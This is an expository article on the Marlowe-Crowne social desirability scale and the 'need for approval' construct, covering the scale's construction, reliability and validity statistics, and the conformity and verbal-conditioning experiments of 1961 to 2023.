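# The approval motive as measured by social desirability scales

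## What a social desirability scale is and what its scores could mean

A social desirability scale is a questionnaire that measures how far a person gives flattering answers about themselves. Respondents usually mark each statement on a list true or false, and their score is the number of answers that match what their society approves of. Psychologists have used such scales since the 1950s, mostly to check whether people describe themselves honestly on other questionnaires. The best known is the Marlowe-Crowne scale, a list of 33 statements from *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology* (Crowne and Marlowe, 1960). Its fourth statement is "I have never intensely disliked anyone". Respondents gain a point for marking it true, and another for marking "I like to gossip at times" false.

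There are three possible explanations for such a point. The answer may be accurate, since a few even-tempered people may never have felt strong dislike. It may come from a response style, a habit of answering that shifts a person's scores regardless of what is true of them. A respondent with a flattering style picks the better-sounding answer to this statement and most others, with little regard to their content. Or the answer may express a need for approval, a lasting wish for other people's good opinion, which the respondent tries to win by appearing to dislike nobody.

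Crowne and Marlowe argued that high scores on their social desirability scale reflect a need for approval. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1991), Crowne recalled that the scale's statements had seemed to them so extreme that few people could agree with them. They inferred that a respondent who did agree was probably giving an untrue answer, and that people who describe themselves too favorably want others to think well of them. Both inferences can be wrong. A statement that is false of most people may still be true of a particular respondent, and a person can give a flattering self-description out of habit, or because they believe it, with no audience in mind. Later researchers distinguished impression management, which is flattering self-description aimed at others, from self-deceptive enhancement, which the person believes.

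Suppose that three students each score 25 out of 33, well above the average of about 14 that Crowne and Marlowe found. Ruth is as patient and considerate as her answers suggest. Paul is neither, but he gives the better-sounding answer on any form, signed or unsigned. Helen wants the researcher to like her, and she tries about as hard to please her teachers and friends. The three answer sheets could be identical. To tell the students apart, a researcher would need other evidence, such as what Ruth's friends report about her, or how Helen answers when she is sure that nobody will connect the sheet with her. Most real respondents are presumably mixtures of the three, which makes the score even harder to interpret.

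The same difficulty arises with whole groups. Nurumov, Hernández-Torrano and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Social Desirability in Collectivist Countries*, gave a 13-item short form of the Marlowe-Crowne scale to 2,461 teachers in Kazakhstan. Between 49% and 97% of them gave the approved answer, depending on the item, which the researchers interpreted as high levels of bias. But when 97% of teachers say they behave well in some way, perhaps most teachers in Kazakhstan do. The survey included no outside check on their conduct, so we cannot tell from the percentages alone whether the answers were true.

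Whether researchers should correct self-reports for social desirability depends on what the scores reflect. *Use of Social Desirability Scales in Clinical Psychology* (Perinelli and Gremigni, 2016), a review of clinical research, lists a study of 676 American college students in which those with higher Marlowe-Crowne scores reported less drinking. If a response style produced the scores, the high scorers probably drink more than they admit, and a researcher should correct their reports upward. If the scores reflect a substantive trait, a real characteristic that shows in behaviour as well as in answers, the high scorers may really drink less than other students, and the correction would introduce an error. A need for approval fits either case, because a student who cares what others think might hide their drinking or cut down on it.

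Crowne (1983), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, wrote that flattering answers can be treated either as test error to be removed or as purposeful behaviour. Crowne held the second view and complained in 1991 that many researchers were still using the scale to decontaminate their data. The habit has lasted, as only four of the 35 studies that Perinelli and Gremigni reviewed took account of personality traits that might explain the scores.

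Recent researchers also disagree about what the scores mean. *Examining the Mediation Role of Emotion Regulation and Hope*, a study of well-being after COVID-19, treats a positive correlation between a quality and the score as a sign that people overstate that quality. By contrast, *Arabic Validation of the Problematic Pornography Consumption Scale* used two adapted items to assess both desirable responding and approval seeking among Egyptian students. One item was about working for top grades to gain others' appreciation. The researchers reverse-scored it, so students who denied seeking appreciation scored higher on social desirability.

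### Correlation, reliability and validity

Most of the evidence in this dispute consists of correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that describes how closely two measurements go together across a group. People's heights in inches and in centimetres correlate +1, because the two always rise in step. Outdoor temperature and household use of heating fuel correlate negatively, because one falls as the other rises. A correlation near 0 means that the two measurements have little or no straight-line relation. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two measurements have in common. Among 120 students, the Marlowe-Crowne scale correlated .35 with an older scale by the psychologist Allen Edwards. The two scales therefore shared about 12% of their variation (.35 × .35), which is low for questionnaires that supposedly measure the same thing.

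Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. One way to estimate it is to give the same test twice. When 31 of Crowne and Marlowe's students took the scale again after a month, their two sets of scores correlated .89.

Another way is to check internal consistency, which is whether people who give the approved answer to one item tend to give it to the others. If answers to the 33 items were unrelated, the variance of the total scores (the square of their standard deviation) could not exceed 33 × 0.25, or about 8. Among the 120 students it was about 33, because answers to different items were related. Crowne and Marlowe's coefficient of internal consistency, calculated on 39 students, was .88, where 1 is perfect. Nurumov and colleagues report values from .72 to .96 in other studies, and *Using a virtual reality role-playing game to enhance interaction dynamics*, a recent study with the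 full 33 items, obtained .68.

High reliability does not help to choose among the explanations, because all three would produce it. Ruth's good temper, Paul's habit and Helen's wish to be liked would each still be there a month later and affect answers to many items.

Researchers need evidence of validity, meaning evidence that the score measures what its users take it to measure. The simplest kind uses a criterion, an outside measure that serves as the standard. For example, a urine sample can check what people report about their drug use. A spouse's opinion might serve as the criterion for "I have never intensely disliked anyone", although a spouse cannot see every private feeling. Leising, Locke and colleagues (2016) describe a related check. If a scale measures only style and no substance, taking its scores into account should bring people's self-ratings closer to the ratings that others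 give them.

Even a perfect criterion for accuracy could show only that Paul's and Helen's answers are inaccurate. It could not show that Helen wants approval and Paul does not, and no laboratory test detects a wish for approval.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, worked out a different procedure for attributes of this kind. They defined a construct as an attribute that a psychologist supposes people have and that shows in test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which a score behaves as the theory of that attribute predicts.

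As an example, Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. As a bare prediction of sweating, the figure needs no interpretation. It needs one when someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might equally measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would also sweat at such news. To decide between the two, Cronbach and Meehl add further findings, which fit anxiety but not ambition. The test correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .55 with the loss of intellectual efficiency under painful electric shock, and .68 with an established anxiety questionnaire. It has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aim, though some would be expected if the test measured ambition.

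Cronbach and Meehl wrote that the procedure at best lets researchers adopt a construct and cannot demonstrate that it is correct. They also held that someone whose predictions repeatedly fail cannot keep claiming that the test measures the construct. Researchers also have to agree on what the construct means. If one psychologist counts only open assault as aggression and another includes repressed hostility, they may disagree about whether the same result supports the test or counts against it. "Need for approval" is open to this kind of disagreement because it could mean eagerness for praise or fear of criticism.

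Applying the procedure to the Marlowe-Crowne scale means finding situations in which the three explanations lead to different predictions. Researchers can, for example, vary how much respondents worry about being judged. *Evaluation apprehension, social desirability, and the interpretation of test correlations* reports such an experiment with 63 Harvard and Radcliffe students, who filled in the Marlowe-Crowne scale and an anxiety questionnaire. Among anonymous students whom the researchers had made apprehensive about evaluation, those with higher social desirability scores reported less anxiety. The link was much weaker among anonymous students who had little apprehension about evaluation.

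If everyone had answered accurately, the situation should have made little difference. A fixed habit of flattering answers would not obviously predict the change either, but concern about being judged does. Still, the 63 students were divided among several conditions, and correlations from such small groups vary a good deal by chance.

### Edwards's scale and the healthy student

Psychologists knew long before 1960 that people could distort their answers to personality questionnaires. Perinelli and Gremigni trace the discussion to 1928 and credit Edwards with the first attempt to measure social desirability itself, in 1957. He worked with the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long true-false questionnaire about symptoms, feelings and conduct that clinicians use to assess mental disorder. The MMPI already had scales for detecting evasive or exaggerated answers, including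 a Lie scale about small faults that nearly everyone has.

Edwards treated social desirability as a property of statements rather than of the people who answer them, much as difficulty is a property of an exam question. Sayer (1972) explains in *The Influence of Social Desirability Response Set and of Conformity* that many judges rate how desirable each statement would be as a description of another person, and the average rating becomes the statement's social desirability value. In a similar project, *Desirability Scale Values and Dispersions for MMPI Items* (Jackson and Messick, 1960), 171 college students rated all 566 MMPI items on a nine-point scale.

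Edwards then compared the ratings with people's answers about themselves. The more desirable a statement was rated, the larger the share of respondents who marked it true. The correlation was .87 in the original study and .89 and .90 in later ones. Because these correlations were calculated across statements, they cannot identify which individuals gave flattering answers about themselves. Edwards took them as evidence that a tendency to give desirable answers affects personality questionnaires in general.

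The psychologist Grant Dahlstrom objected, as Sayer reports, that the respondents might be describing themselves accurately. If most people do what they approve of, the same correlation would appear. Dahlstrom also suspected that the method was circular, since judges may rate a statement as desirable because it is true of themselves.

Edwards built a scale to measure the tendency in individuals. He took statements from three of the MMPI's validity scales and from an anxiety questionnaire, and had ten judges sort them into desirable and undesirable. He kept only the statements on which all ten agreed. The short version has 39 statements.

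Scores on Edwards's scale were closely related to scores on many other MMPI scales. In 1962 Edwards and two colleagues analyzed 58 scales using factor analysis, a method of looking for a few dimensions that underlie many correlations. The largest dimension accounted for 38% of the total variation, and Edwards's scale correlated .97 with it. He concluded that several MMPI scales, despite their names, were measuring desirable responding.

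The result could instead mean that Edwards's scale is another measure of mental health. According to Sayer, Jack Block obtained independent personality descriptions of people who scored high and low on the dimensions that others had attributed to response styles. The descriptions matched the content of the items, in that people who reported good adjustment also seemed well adjusted to those who described them.

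Crowne and Marlowe explained this weakness in 1960 with the example of an ordinary student. One of Edwards's items is about fitful and disturbed sleep, and another is about worrying quite a bit over possible misfortunes. A student who sleeps well and worries little gains two points by denying both, as does one who has both problems and conceals them. Because serious symptoms are rare among undergraduates, a high score in this group may only reflect good health.

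Their data supported the criticism. The 120 students averaged almost 32 out of 39 on Edwards's scale, so the typical student scored near the top. Ten judges rated how much maladjustment the undesirable answers implied, from 1 (extremely well adjusted) to 5 (extremely maladjusted). Edwards's items averaged 3.9, compared with 2.8 for the statements Crowne and Marlowe collected. In a smaller group of up to 37 students, Edwards's scores correlated −.75 with an anxiety scale, −.77 with the MMPI's schizophrenia scale and −.80 with its scale for obsessive worry and fears. These correlations are nearly as high as the tests' reliability allows. Crowne and Marlowe doubted that anyone could still interpret the scales as measuring different things.

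They granted that none of this matters to a researcher who only wants to know how desirable a statement is. It matters when the score is meant to reflect the respondent's wish to look good. They therefore needed statements on which a healthy and truthful student would not score high, and they looked for them in everyday behavior that people approve of but seldom practice.

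## The 1960 scale and the claim that it measured a need for approval

Crowne and Marlowe began work on their scale in the summer of 1959. Crowne recalled that they thought up some statements one afternoon in an office at Ohio State University and borrowed a few more from the MMPI. According to the 1960 paper, they also consulted several current personality inventories. They required that neither answer to a statement more than minimally suggest mental disorder. Like their scale, the MMPI's Lie scale relies on behavior that is approved but uncommon, and five of the final statements are identical or nearly identical to Lie items. Crowne and Marlowe thought their statements were probably less extreme.

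Crowne and Marlowe gave 50 statements to ten judges, who were faculty members and graduate students in the psychology department. Each judge decided whether "true" or "false" was the socially desirable answer from the point of view of college students. All ten agreed on 36 statements, and nine of the ten agreed on another 11. Crowne and Marlowe kept only these 47.

Next, 76 students in two introductory psychology courses answered the 47 statements. For each statement, Crowne and Marlowe checked whether students with high total scores gave the approved answer more often than students with low totals. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level for 33 statements, which became the final scale. This method selects statements whose answers go together, but they could go together because of good temper, a habit of describing oneself favorably, or a wish for approval.

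The approved answer is "true" for 18 of the statements and "false" for 15. This near balance guards against acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. A student who marked every statement true would score 18, close to the average, as would the score of 15 for marking every statement false. Crowne and Marlowe concluded that a response set was a highly improbable explanation of the scores. Their conclusion is fair for acquiescence, but a habit of choosing the better-sounding answer would raise scores on both kinds of statement.

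### Scoring the questionnaire

Students received the questionnaire under the neutral title "Personal Reaction Inventory". Suppose that a student named Anna answers six of the statements as follows.

| Statement | Approved answer | Anna's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am always careful about my manner of dress. | True | True | 1 |
| I can remember "playing sick" to get out of something. | False | True | 0 |
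| I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake. | True | True | 1 |
| There have been occasions when I felt like smashing things. | False | False | 1 |
| I have almost never felt the urge to tell someone off. | True | False | 0 |
| I have never felt that I was punished without cause. | True | True | 1 |

Anna has four points out of six.

The 120 students in the 1960 study averaged 13.72, with a standard deviation of 5.78, and their scores roughly followed a bell curve. In such a distribution, about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average, here between about 8 and 19.5. About three in a hundred would score 25 or more, as Ruth, Paul and Helen did.

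Some later researchers label ranges of scores. *The measurement scale of resilience among family caregivers of children with cancer* describes 0 to 8 as low social desirability, 9 to 19 as moderate and 20 to 33 as high. These limits are nearly one standard deviation below and above the 1960 average, so a "high" scorer is someone who scores above about five sixths of the original students. The label does not imply any particular amount of exaggeration.

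### Reliability in 1960 and later

The internal consistency of .88 and the retest correlation of .89 both came from one abnormal psychology class. The statements had been selected using the answers of a separate group of 76 students. This separation helps because chance patterns in the first group's answers would have inflated the internal consistency.

We can use a scale's reliability to calculate the margin of error for one person's score. The standard error of measurement is the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of one minus the reliability, or 5.78 × √(1 − .88), which is about 2. A student's observed score will usually be within four points of the average they would get over many equivalent questionnaires. A score of 25 is clearly different from one of 14, but the difference between 14 and 17 could easily be measurement error.

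Later samples have mostly given lower figures. For Spanish university students the coefficient was .78, with an average score of 15.83. *Pets, protected animals and farm animals*, a study of attitudes to animal abuse, used 18 of the Spanish items and obtained .64 on a similar coefficient. The shorter length could account for nearly all of that drop, since by the standard formula for shortened tests, cutting a scale from 33 items to 18 should lower its reliability from .78 to about .66.

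Vu, Tran and colleagues (2011), in *Reliability of the Marlowe-Crowne social desirability scale*, tested 455 unmarried people aged 15 to 24 in four African countries with a translated version. They had removed five statements that did not suit the setting, including those about restaurant manners and checking one's car before a long trip. Internal consistency was .80 in Ethiopia, .70 in Uganda, .66 in Mozambique and .63 in Kenya. Length cannot explain these results, because going from 33 items to 28 should have lowered Crowne and Marlowe's .88 only to about .86. Vu and colleagues suggest that the ideas behind the items, which came from American life, may be less relevant elsewhere.

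The 33 statements also appear to measure more than one thing. *The Marlowe-Crowne affair* (Barger, 2002) analyzed two samples totaling 867 people and found several dimensions in the full scale. High internal consistency does not rule this out, because a long questionnaire can be consistent overall and still contain distinct clusters of items. For *An item level evaluation of the Marlowe-Crowne Social Desirability Scale*, Vésteinsdóttir, Reips and colleagues (2017) examined the answers of 536 members of an Icelandic internet panel and interviewed 40 people about the items. They dropped ten of the 33 items for performing poorly.

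If a single need for approval produced the scores, the items should form something close to a single dimension. Several dimensions do not refute the theory, since one motive can show more strongly in some areas of life than in others, but they mean that two people can reach the same total for different reasons.

### Correlations with the clinical scales

Crowne and Marlowe's main evidence that their scale improved on Edwards's came from the MMPI. The abnormal psychology students completed both social desirability scales on one day and the MMPI about a month later. Thirty-seven of them finished the main MMPI scales, and the table shows some of the correlations.

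| MMPI scale | Marlowe-Crowne scale | Edwards's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Psychasthenia (obsessive worry and fears) | −.30 | −.80 |
| Schizophrenia | −.40 | −.77 |
| Psychopathic deviate (conflict with social rules) | −.41 | −.73 |
| Depression | −.27 | −.72 |
| Hypochondriasis (worry about bodily health) | −.30 | −.62 |
| Lie | .54 | .22 |

The Marlowe-Crowne scale shared about 9% of its variation with psychasthenia, compared with 64% for Edwards's scale. The Marlowe-Crowne scale correlated most strongly with the Lie scale, as expected, since both were built on the same principle, although the items they have in common must account for part of that correlation.

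With 37 students, each of these figures is imprecise. A 95% confidence interval expresses that imprecision as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. For a correlation, the usual method first converts r into z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], whose sampling error is easier to handle. For r = −.30, z is −.31. The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), which is .17 for 37 students, and 1.96 standard errors on either side of z give a range from −.65 to .03. Converted back into correlations, the interval is −.57 to .03.

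Students with high scores on the Marlowe-Crowne scale may therefore report far fewer obsessive worries than other students, or no fewer. The correlation of −.80 for Edwards's scale has an interval from −.89 to −.64. This does not overlap with the Marlowe-Crowne interval, so the difference between the scales is unlikely to be due to sampling error. The two scales correlated at .35 among 120 students, with an interval from .18 to .50.

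Crowne and Marlowe proposed that the smaller correlations show more accurately how much of the variation in MMPI scores comes from differences in the need to give desirable answers. The correlations do not establish this, because a correlation of −.30 would also appear if people with few worries really were somewhat more patient and considerate. The comparison with Edwards's scale shows that the new scale depends much less on the absence of symptoms, but it does not show what the new scale measures instead.

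Crowne and Marlowe also interpreted the scale's correlation of .21 with the MMPI's paranoia scale. They suggested that people with a high need for approval might be suspicious of others' motives, though they acknowledged that the correlation was not significant. The estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from −.12 to .50.

### From answers to a motive

The 1960 paper defines social desirability as the need "to obtain approval by responding in a culturally appropriate ...". This wording includes a motive in the definition of the thing measured. To see what supports it, it helps to write out the reasoning as four premises:

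1. The behaviors that earn points are approved but rare.
2. People who claim many of them are therefore mostly giving inaccurate answers.
3. They give inaccurate answers because they want approval.
4. The want is lasting and also affects what they do outside tests.

Crowne and Marlowe had judges rate desirability and maladjustment, but they did not measure how common the described behaviors were. The students' answers give some reason to doubt that the behaviors were rare. If each approved answer were true of only one student in ten, a truthful class would average 3.3 points. The actual average was 13.72, about 42% of the maximum. Either many of the behaviors were fairly common, or the typical student gave about ten false answers. In the second case, high scorers would differ from their classmates only in how much they exaggerated.

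Some statements are worded so that people can easily agree with them truthfully. For example, "I always try to practice what I preach" requires only trying. A student who never takes long car trips can truthfully agree that they never take one without checking the car's safety. Other statements are more demanding, such as the one about never having been irked by people with very different ideas.

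Approved answers were even more common in the African samples. Averages ranged from 15.7 out of 28 in Kenya to 20.6 in Mozambique, or 56% to 74% of the possible points. The respondents had reason to present themselves well, since they were answering interviewers face to face in a survey that evaluated an HIV prevention program promoting abstinence and fidelity. Still, the difference between countries shows that it is risky to assume an answer is improbable because Crowne and Marlowe judged it so in Ohio.

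Whether high scorers are mostly inaccurate depends on how many people each statement is actually true of, and those frequencies are missing. Suppose 42 students in a class of 100 mark "I have never deliberately said something that hurt someone's feelings" as true. If it is true of ten students and all ten say so, 32 of the 42 claims are false. If it is true of 30 and all 30 say so, only 12 are false. The answers are the same in both cases, but inferring that a student who marked it true was exaggerating would usually be right only in the first.

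A high total is more suspicious than a single claim, because it requires many unlikely things to be true of the same person. But these things are not independent, so their probabilities cannot simply be multiplied. Someone who is courteous to disagreeable people probably also feels like smashing things less often than most, so a few unusually mild people could get a high score by answering truthfully.

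Prisoners offer a rough comparison because their conduct had certainly fallen short of public standards. Fisher and Parsons (1962), in *The Performance of Male Prisoners on the Marlowe-Crowne Social Desirability Scale*, tested 80 white male prisoners and found a significantly higher average score than in the normative group of students. The prisoners are unlikely to have been better behaved than the students, so the result gives the premise some support. However, a criminal conviction does not show that a man gossips or resents returning favors. Prisoners with lower intelligence scores also scored higher on the scale, so a difference in intelligence between the groups may explain part of the gap. Prisoners may also have practical reasons to look good on a psychologist's form.

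High scorers' inaccurate answers may not come from wanting approval. Some may read "never" as "hardly ever", and others may believe their own flattering answers. Crowne and Marlowe allowed for something similar when they criticized Edwards's scale, writing that some respondents might conceal their symptoms "consciously or unconsciously". If people can hide worries from themselves, they can presumably hide a bad temper too, and they need not be trying to win over the researcher.

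The 1960 study could not separate these possibilities because it did not vary the audience. The published summary also describes the motive slightly differently, as a need to respond in culturally sanctioned ways. A person could feel that need out of a sense of propriety while caring little about what the researcher thinks.

The third statement is particularly awkward for the theory because finding it hard to go on with one's work without encouragement is almost what people ordinarily mean by depending on approval. The approved answer is "false", so a student who relies heavily on encouragement and admits it loses the point, while a self-sufficient student who answers truthfully gains it. The statements about doubting one's ability to succeed and giving something up through lack of confidence may work in a similar way. The scale can detect a need for approval only in people who express it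 by denying their weaknesses, and people who express it by asking for reassurance may get low scores.

Crowne and Marlowe deliberately made the scale indirect. Crowne wrote in 1983 that people who described themselves favorably on it also tended to have "normal" and "adjusted" scores on other personality tests, and that he and Marlowe therefore considered the scale an indirect measure of need for approval. They had expected that pattern, but genuinely well-adjusted people would produce it too.

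The retest correlation is the only evidence in the 1960 paper on whether the need for approval is lasting and shows outside tests. With 31 students, its confidence interval runs from .78 to .95, so the scores were stable over a month. But a month is short for a disposition that is supposed to be part of someone's personality, and the students answered the same questions both times, so the correlation can't show whether the need appears outside tests.

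The paper reports no behavior other than answers to questionnaires. Crowne and Marlowe had objected that the attitudes behind Edwards's scale might have little generality and be unrelated to social behavior, and in 1960 the same objection applied to their own scale. Crowne later acknowledged that they still had to show that the scores predicted approval-seeking outside testing situations. They had already begun a series of experiments for that purpose.

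## Conformity and persuasion experiments, 1961 to 1973

People who depend on others' approval should find it hard to disagree with them. Crowne recalled that he and Marlowe therefore expected high scorers on their scale to be compliant, conforming and easy to influence. In a 1961 definition, quoted by Hicks (1964) in *Social Self and the Social Desirability Motive*, they also described such people as needing approval and believing that culturally acceptable behavior will bring it. The prediction depends on this belief, because a student who expects to win approval by being original has no reason to go along with a group.

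Experiments on social influence could help tell Ruth, Paul and Helen apart. Helen wants people to like her, so she should give way when they disagree with her. Paul habitually flatters himself on forms, but that gives him no reason to misreport the length of a line. Ruth is harder to predict, since a considerate person might agree with others just to spare them embarrassment.

### Pleasing the experimenter

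In 1961 Marlowe and Crowne gave students a long, dull task and then asked what they thought of it. High scorers on the Marlowe-Crowne scale described it more favorably than low scorers did, a difference significant at the 5% level according to Schultz (1965), in *The Effects of Positive and Negative Verbal Reinforcement on the Verbal Behavior*. Brown (1973), in *Need for Approval and the Effects of Normative and Competitive Incentives*, adds that the students could not leave and that high scorers volunteered for another experiment of the same kind. Hicks reports that when Marlowe and Crowne divided the students by their scores on Edwards's scale instead, the groups did not differ significantly in their opinions of the task.

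The comparison with Edwards's scale suggests that the new scale measured something other than good mental health. It does not distinguish Paul from Helen, because rating a task politely on a questionnaire is much like rating oneself politely on one. Volunteering is better evidence if the students expected the experimenter to accept their offer, since it could then take up an afternoon.

Barry (1974), in *Social desirability, evaluative feedback, and concept attainment*, describes two later studies of compliance. Olsen found in 1967 that high scorers volunteered more often for psychology experiments, especially when they expected to do well. In 1968 Lanyon and Drotar found that high scorers would cheat to please an experimenter who urged them to. The cheating is hard to reconcile with the idea that high scorers are as upright as they say they are. However, Schultz cites a 1962 study in which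 McGee found no real relation between several behavioral tasks and several questionnaires, including the Marlowe-Crowne scale.

An experimenter's wishes can also conflict with a participant's wish to look good. Schlappe (1970), in *Performance Expectancy as a Determinant of Actual Performance*, created such a conflict for 46 psychology students at Michigan State University. The students took a fake test of social sensitivity and were told they were bad at it. On the last round, some unexpectedly got a high score, while the others got another low one. Each student then repeated that round. Students would keep their answers if they were content with the score and change them if they wanted a different one.

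Schlappe told half the students that the analysis required consistent scores and the rest that the test gave an accurate picture of their personality. Among students who had just received another low score, those high on the Marlowe-Crowne scale changed significantly more answers after the personality instructions than after the consistency instructions. They tried to improve when the score reflected on them, and were more willing to leave a bad score alone when the experimenter seemed to want consistent scores. Students low on the scale showed a slight opposite tendency. Among students who had just done well, the instructions made almost no difference.

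Schlappe concluded that only high scorers complied with the experimenter's demand, and only when a good result seemed out of reach. This fits the idea that high scorers seek approval from whichever source is available. But the study divided 46 students into eight groups of about six, and a pattern this specific could easily be due to chance in groups that small.

### Nods, "mm hm" and "good"

In a verbal conditioning experiment, a person talks or makes up sentences while the experimenter responds to one kind of word with a small sign of approval. If the person starts using that kind of word more often, the approval has presumably acted as a reward. Approval should be a stronger reward for people who need it more.

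In a 1961 experiment by Crowne and Strickland, as Brown describes it, the experimenter nodded and said "mm hm" after every plural noun a participant said. High scorers on the Marlowe-Crowne scale then used more plural nouns than low scorers. This difference did not appear in a control group that received no response, so high scorers did not simply use more plurals in general. Schultz reports that high scorers were also more affected by negative reinforcement. Marlowe obtained a similar result in 1962 when the experimenter approved of favorable remarks that students made about themselves.

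In a third experiment, which Marlowe and three colleagues published in 1964, students first watched confederates, who were secretly working with the experimenter, make up sentences. Some students saw the experimenter approve whenever a confederate used "I" or "we", and others saw no approval. Only high scorers who had watched the approval significantly increased their own use of the two pronouns. Nobody had yet rewarded these students, so they had apparently worked out what the experimenter liked and acted on it.

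Brown's account gives no direct comparison of high and low scorers in this third experiment. An increase can be significant in one group and fall just short of significance in another even when the two groups hardly differ. Concluding that high scorers respond more would require a test of the difference between the groups.

Critics also doubted that such experiments involved conditioning. Schultz cites Dulany, who found in 1961 that people changed their speech only if they had noticed which words earned approval. On that view, participants guess what the experimenter wants and then decide whether to provide it. This would be consistent with Crowne and Marlowe's theory, as long as high scorers are at least as good at noticing as low scorers.

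For *Data Desirability, Experimenter Expectancy, and the Results of Psychological Research* (1966), Rosenthal, Kohn and colleagues recruited 60 women from a Boston secretarial school. Each woman made up 80 sentences from a list of verbs, starting each with a pronoun of her choice. During the last 60, the experimenter said "good" whenever she chose "I" or "we". The women's Marlowe-Crowne scores were unrelated to how much their use of the two pronouns increased, which does not fit so well with the idea that the scale measures an approval motive.

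A study of 60 people can rule out a strong relation but not a weak one. It would detect a true correlation of .40 about nine times out of ten, but would miss one of .20 about two times out of three.

High scorers were also less aware of what the experimenter was rewarding (r = −.30, 95% confidence interval −.52 to −.05). This result does not fit the theory well, since people who are eager for approval might be expected to watch for signs of it. But Rosenthal and colleagues measured awareness by asking the women what they thought the experiment was about, and some high scorers may have noticed the pattern and preferred not to say so.

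High scorers arrived earlier for the experiment (r = .40), an incidental finding that supports the idea that the scores predict behavior outside questionnaires. They might have come early to make a good impression or because they were considerate.

Rosenthal and colleagues mainly wanted to see how experimenters influence their own results. They led some of their 19 experimenters, graduate students in engineering and applied physics, to expect conditioning and others to expect none. Separately, they led some to regard conditioning as flattering to themselves and others to regard it as unflattering. The women's use of "I" and "we" rose by about three per 20 sentences when the experimenters' expectations matched their wishes, but by only about one when the two conflicted. An experimenter who knew which participants had high Marlowe-Crowne scores might therefore produce the predicted difference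 without meaning to.

Schultz tried a more natural conversation with 93 women at Loyola University in Chicago. Each woman gave her opinions on three topics, supposedly for an attitude survey, and Schultz timed how long she talked. On the second topic he said nothing to one group, praised another group's arguments ("good point"), and told the third group that theirs were weak.

| Schultz's response | Average time on the second topic | Correlation of time with Marlowe-Crowne score |
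|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 seconds | .28 |
| Praise | 86.7 seconds | .13 |
| Criticism | 200.4 seconds | .04 |

None of the correlations was significant. Praise had no effect on average, so the praised group offers only a weak test of whether high scorers respond more to praise. Criticism more than doubled the talking time, but high scorers did not respond to it noticeably more than low scorers. With 31 women in each group, the confidence interval for the correlation of .04 runs from about −.32 to .39, so a moderate relation in either direction remains possible. It is also unclear how a need for approval would affect a woman's response to criticism, since she might talk longer to win the experimenter over or stop to avoid further criticism.

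Brown describes a study that Epstein published in 1964, using a separate scale of need for approval for children aged seven to twelve. When the experimenter said "good" after hostile verbs, children with high need for approval used more of them, and children with low need did not. The high scorers responded to the approval of the adult in the room, as Crowne and Marlowe's theory would predict. If they had mainly wanted to behave properly, they should have been slower to pick up hostile words, because adults generally disapprove of hostility in children.

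Approval does not always improve performance. Barry predicted that high scorers on the Marlowe-Crowne scale would solve concept problems more efficiently when the experimenter approved of their answers, but they were less efficient than the other groups. Barry suggested that the approval had distracted them. This is possible, and would mean that approval did matter to them, but he proposed it only after his prediction had failed.

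### Disagreeing with a group

The best-known test of conformity is the one the psychologist Solomon Asch used in the 1950s. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* describes the task, in which participants say aloud which of three lines is as long as a standard line. The answer is obvious, but on certain trials a group of confederates all give the same wrong answer before the real participant speaks. Asch's participants gave wrong answers on about 37% of these trials.

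In 1962, Strickland and Crowne tested 64 female students on a version that used sounds instead of lines. Those with high Marlowe-Crowne scores conformed more, and Schultz gives the significance level as 1%. This result is more informative than the ratings of the dull task, because a habit of describing oneself favorably does not explain why someone would misreport a sound.

Crowne remembered one woman with a strong need for approval who conformed almost completely. When an interviewer asked her why afterwards, she replied brightly, "That's teamwork, isn't it?" He and Marlowe thought they had found their perfect example, but her remark also fits someone who sincerely values cooperation and thought the task called for it, a person more like Ruth than Helen.

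The significance level gives a rough idea of how large the difference was. If Strickland and Crowne compared two groups of 32, a difference significant at the 1% level must have been at least two thirds of a standard deviation. A difference of exactly that size would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 1.2 standard deviations, so the true effect could be anywhere from slight to very large.

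Converting this difference into a correlation requires knowing how the researchers formed the groups. Many of these studies divided participants into high and low scorers and compared the averages. If scores correlate .30 with conformity, the upper and lower halves of the sample will differ in conformity by about 0.5 standard deviations, and the top and bottom quarters by about 0.75. Leaving out the middle of the sample therefore makes the same relation look about 50% stronger. Dividing at the midpoint makes real relations harder to detect, because it treats a student just above the average like one with a score of 30.

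In Strickland and Crowne's study, a difference of two thirds of a standard deviation between the groups would imply a correlation of about .40 if the groups were halves of the sample, but only about .26 if they were the extreme quarters of a larger sample. Even a correlation of .40 leaves 84% of the variation in conformity unexplained.

Crowne and Liverant then asked which high scorers conform, in a study published in 1963 that separately measured how well each participant expected to do. According to Brown's summary, high scorers whose goal-setting showed little self-confidence and an effort to avoid failure conformed much more than low scorers. Hicks notes that Crowne and Liverant related this to Julian Rotter's social learning theory. In that theory, what people do depends on both how much they value a goal and whether they expect to reach it. A student who wants approval but doubts that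 good judgment will earn it has a reason to agree, which is safer.

A simpler explanation, which does not involve approval, is that people with little confidence in their own judgment may take the group's answer as information. If five others report hearing something different, an unsure listener can reasonably conclude that they are right. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could let some participants answer where the group cannot hear them. Those who conformed for approval should then stop, while those who trusted the group's judgment should continue.

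Crowne wrote in 1991 that a series of experiments had strongly confirmed the prediction about social influence. That fairly describes the studies he, Marlowe and their collaborators published on verbal conditioning and group pressure, but other researchers have had less success confirming the prediction.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern and analyzed the answers of 202. Each sat with five confederates and judged ten sets of lines, six of which the confederates got wrong. Participants followed the group on 33% of those trials, close to Asch's figure. In a second condition, where each correct answer earned one Swiss franc, participants still followed the group on 25%. The study reproduced the effect of group pressure but not the link with need for approval, since scores on a ten-item version of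 the Marlowe-Crowne scale did not significantly predict how often people conformed.

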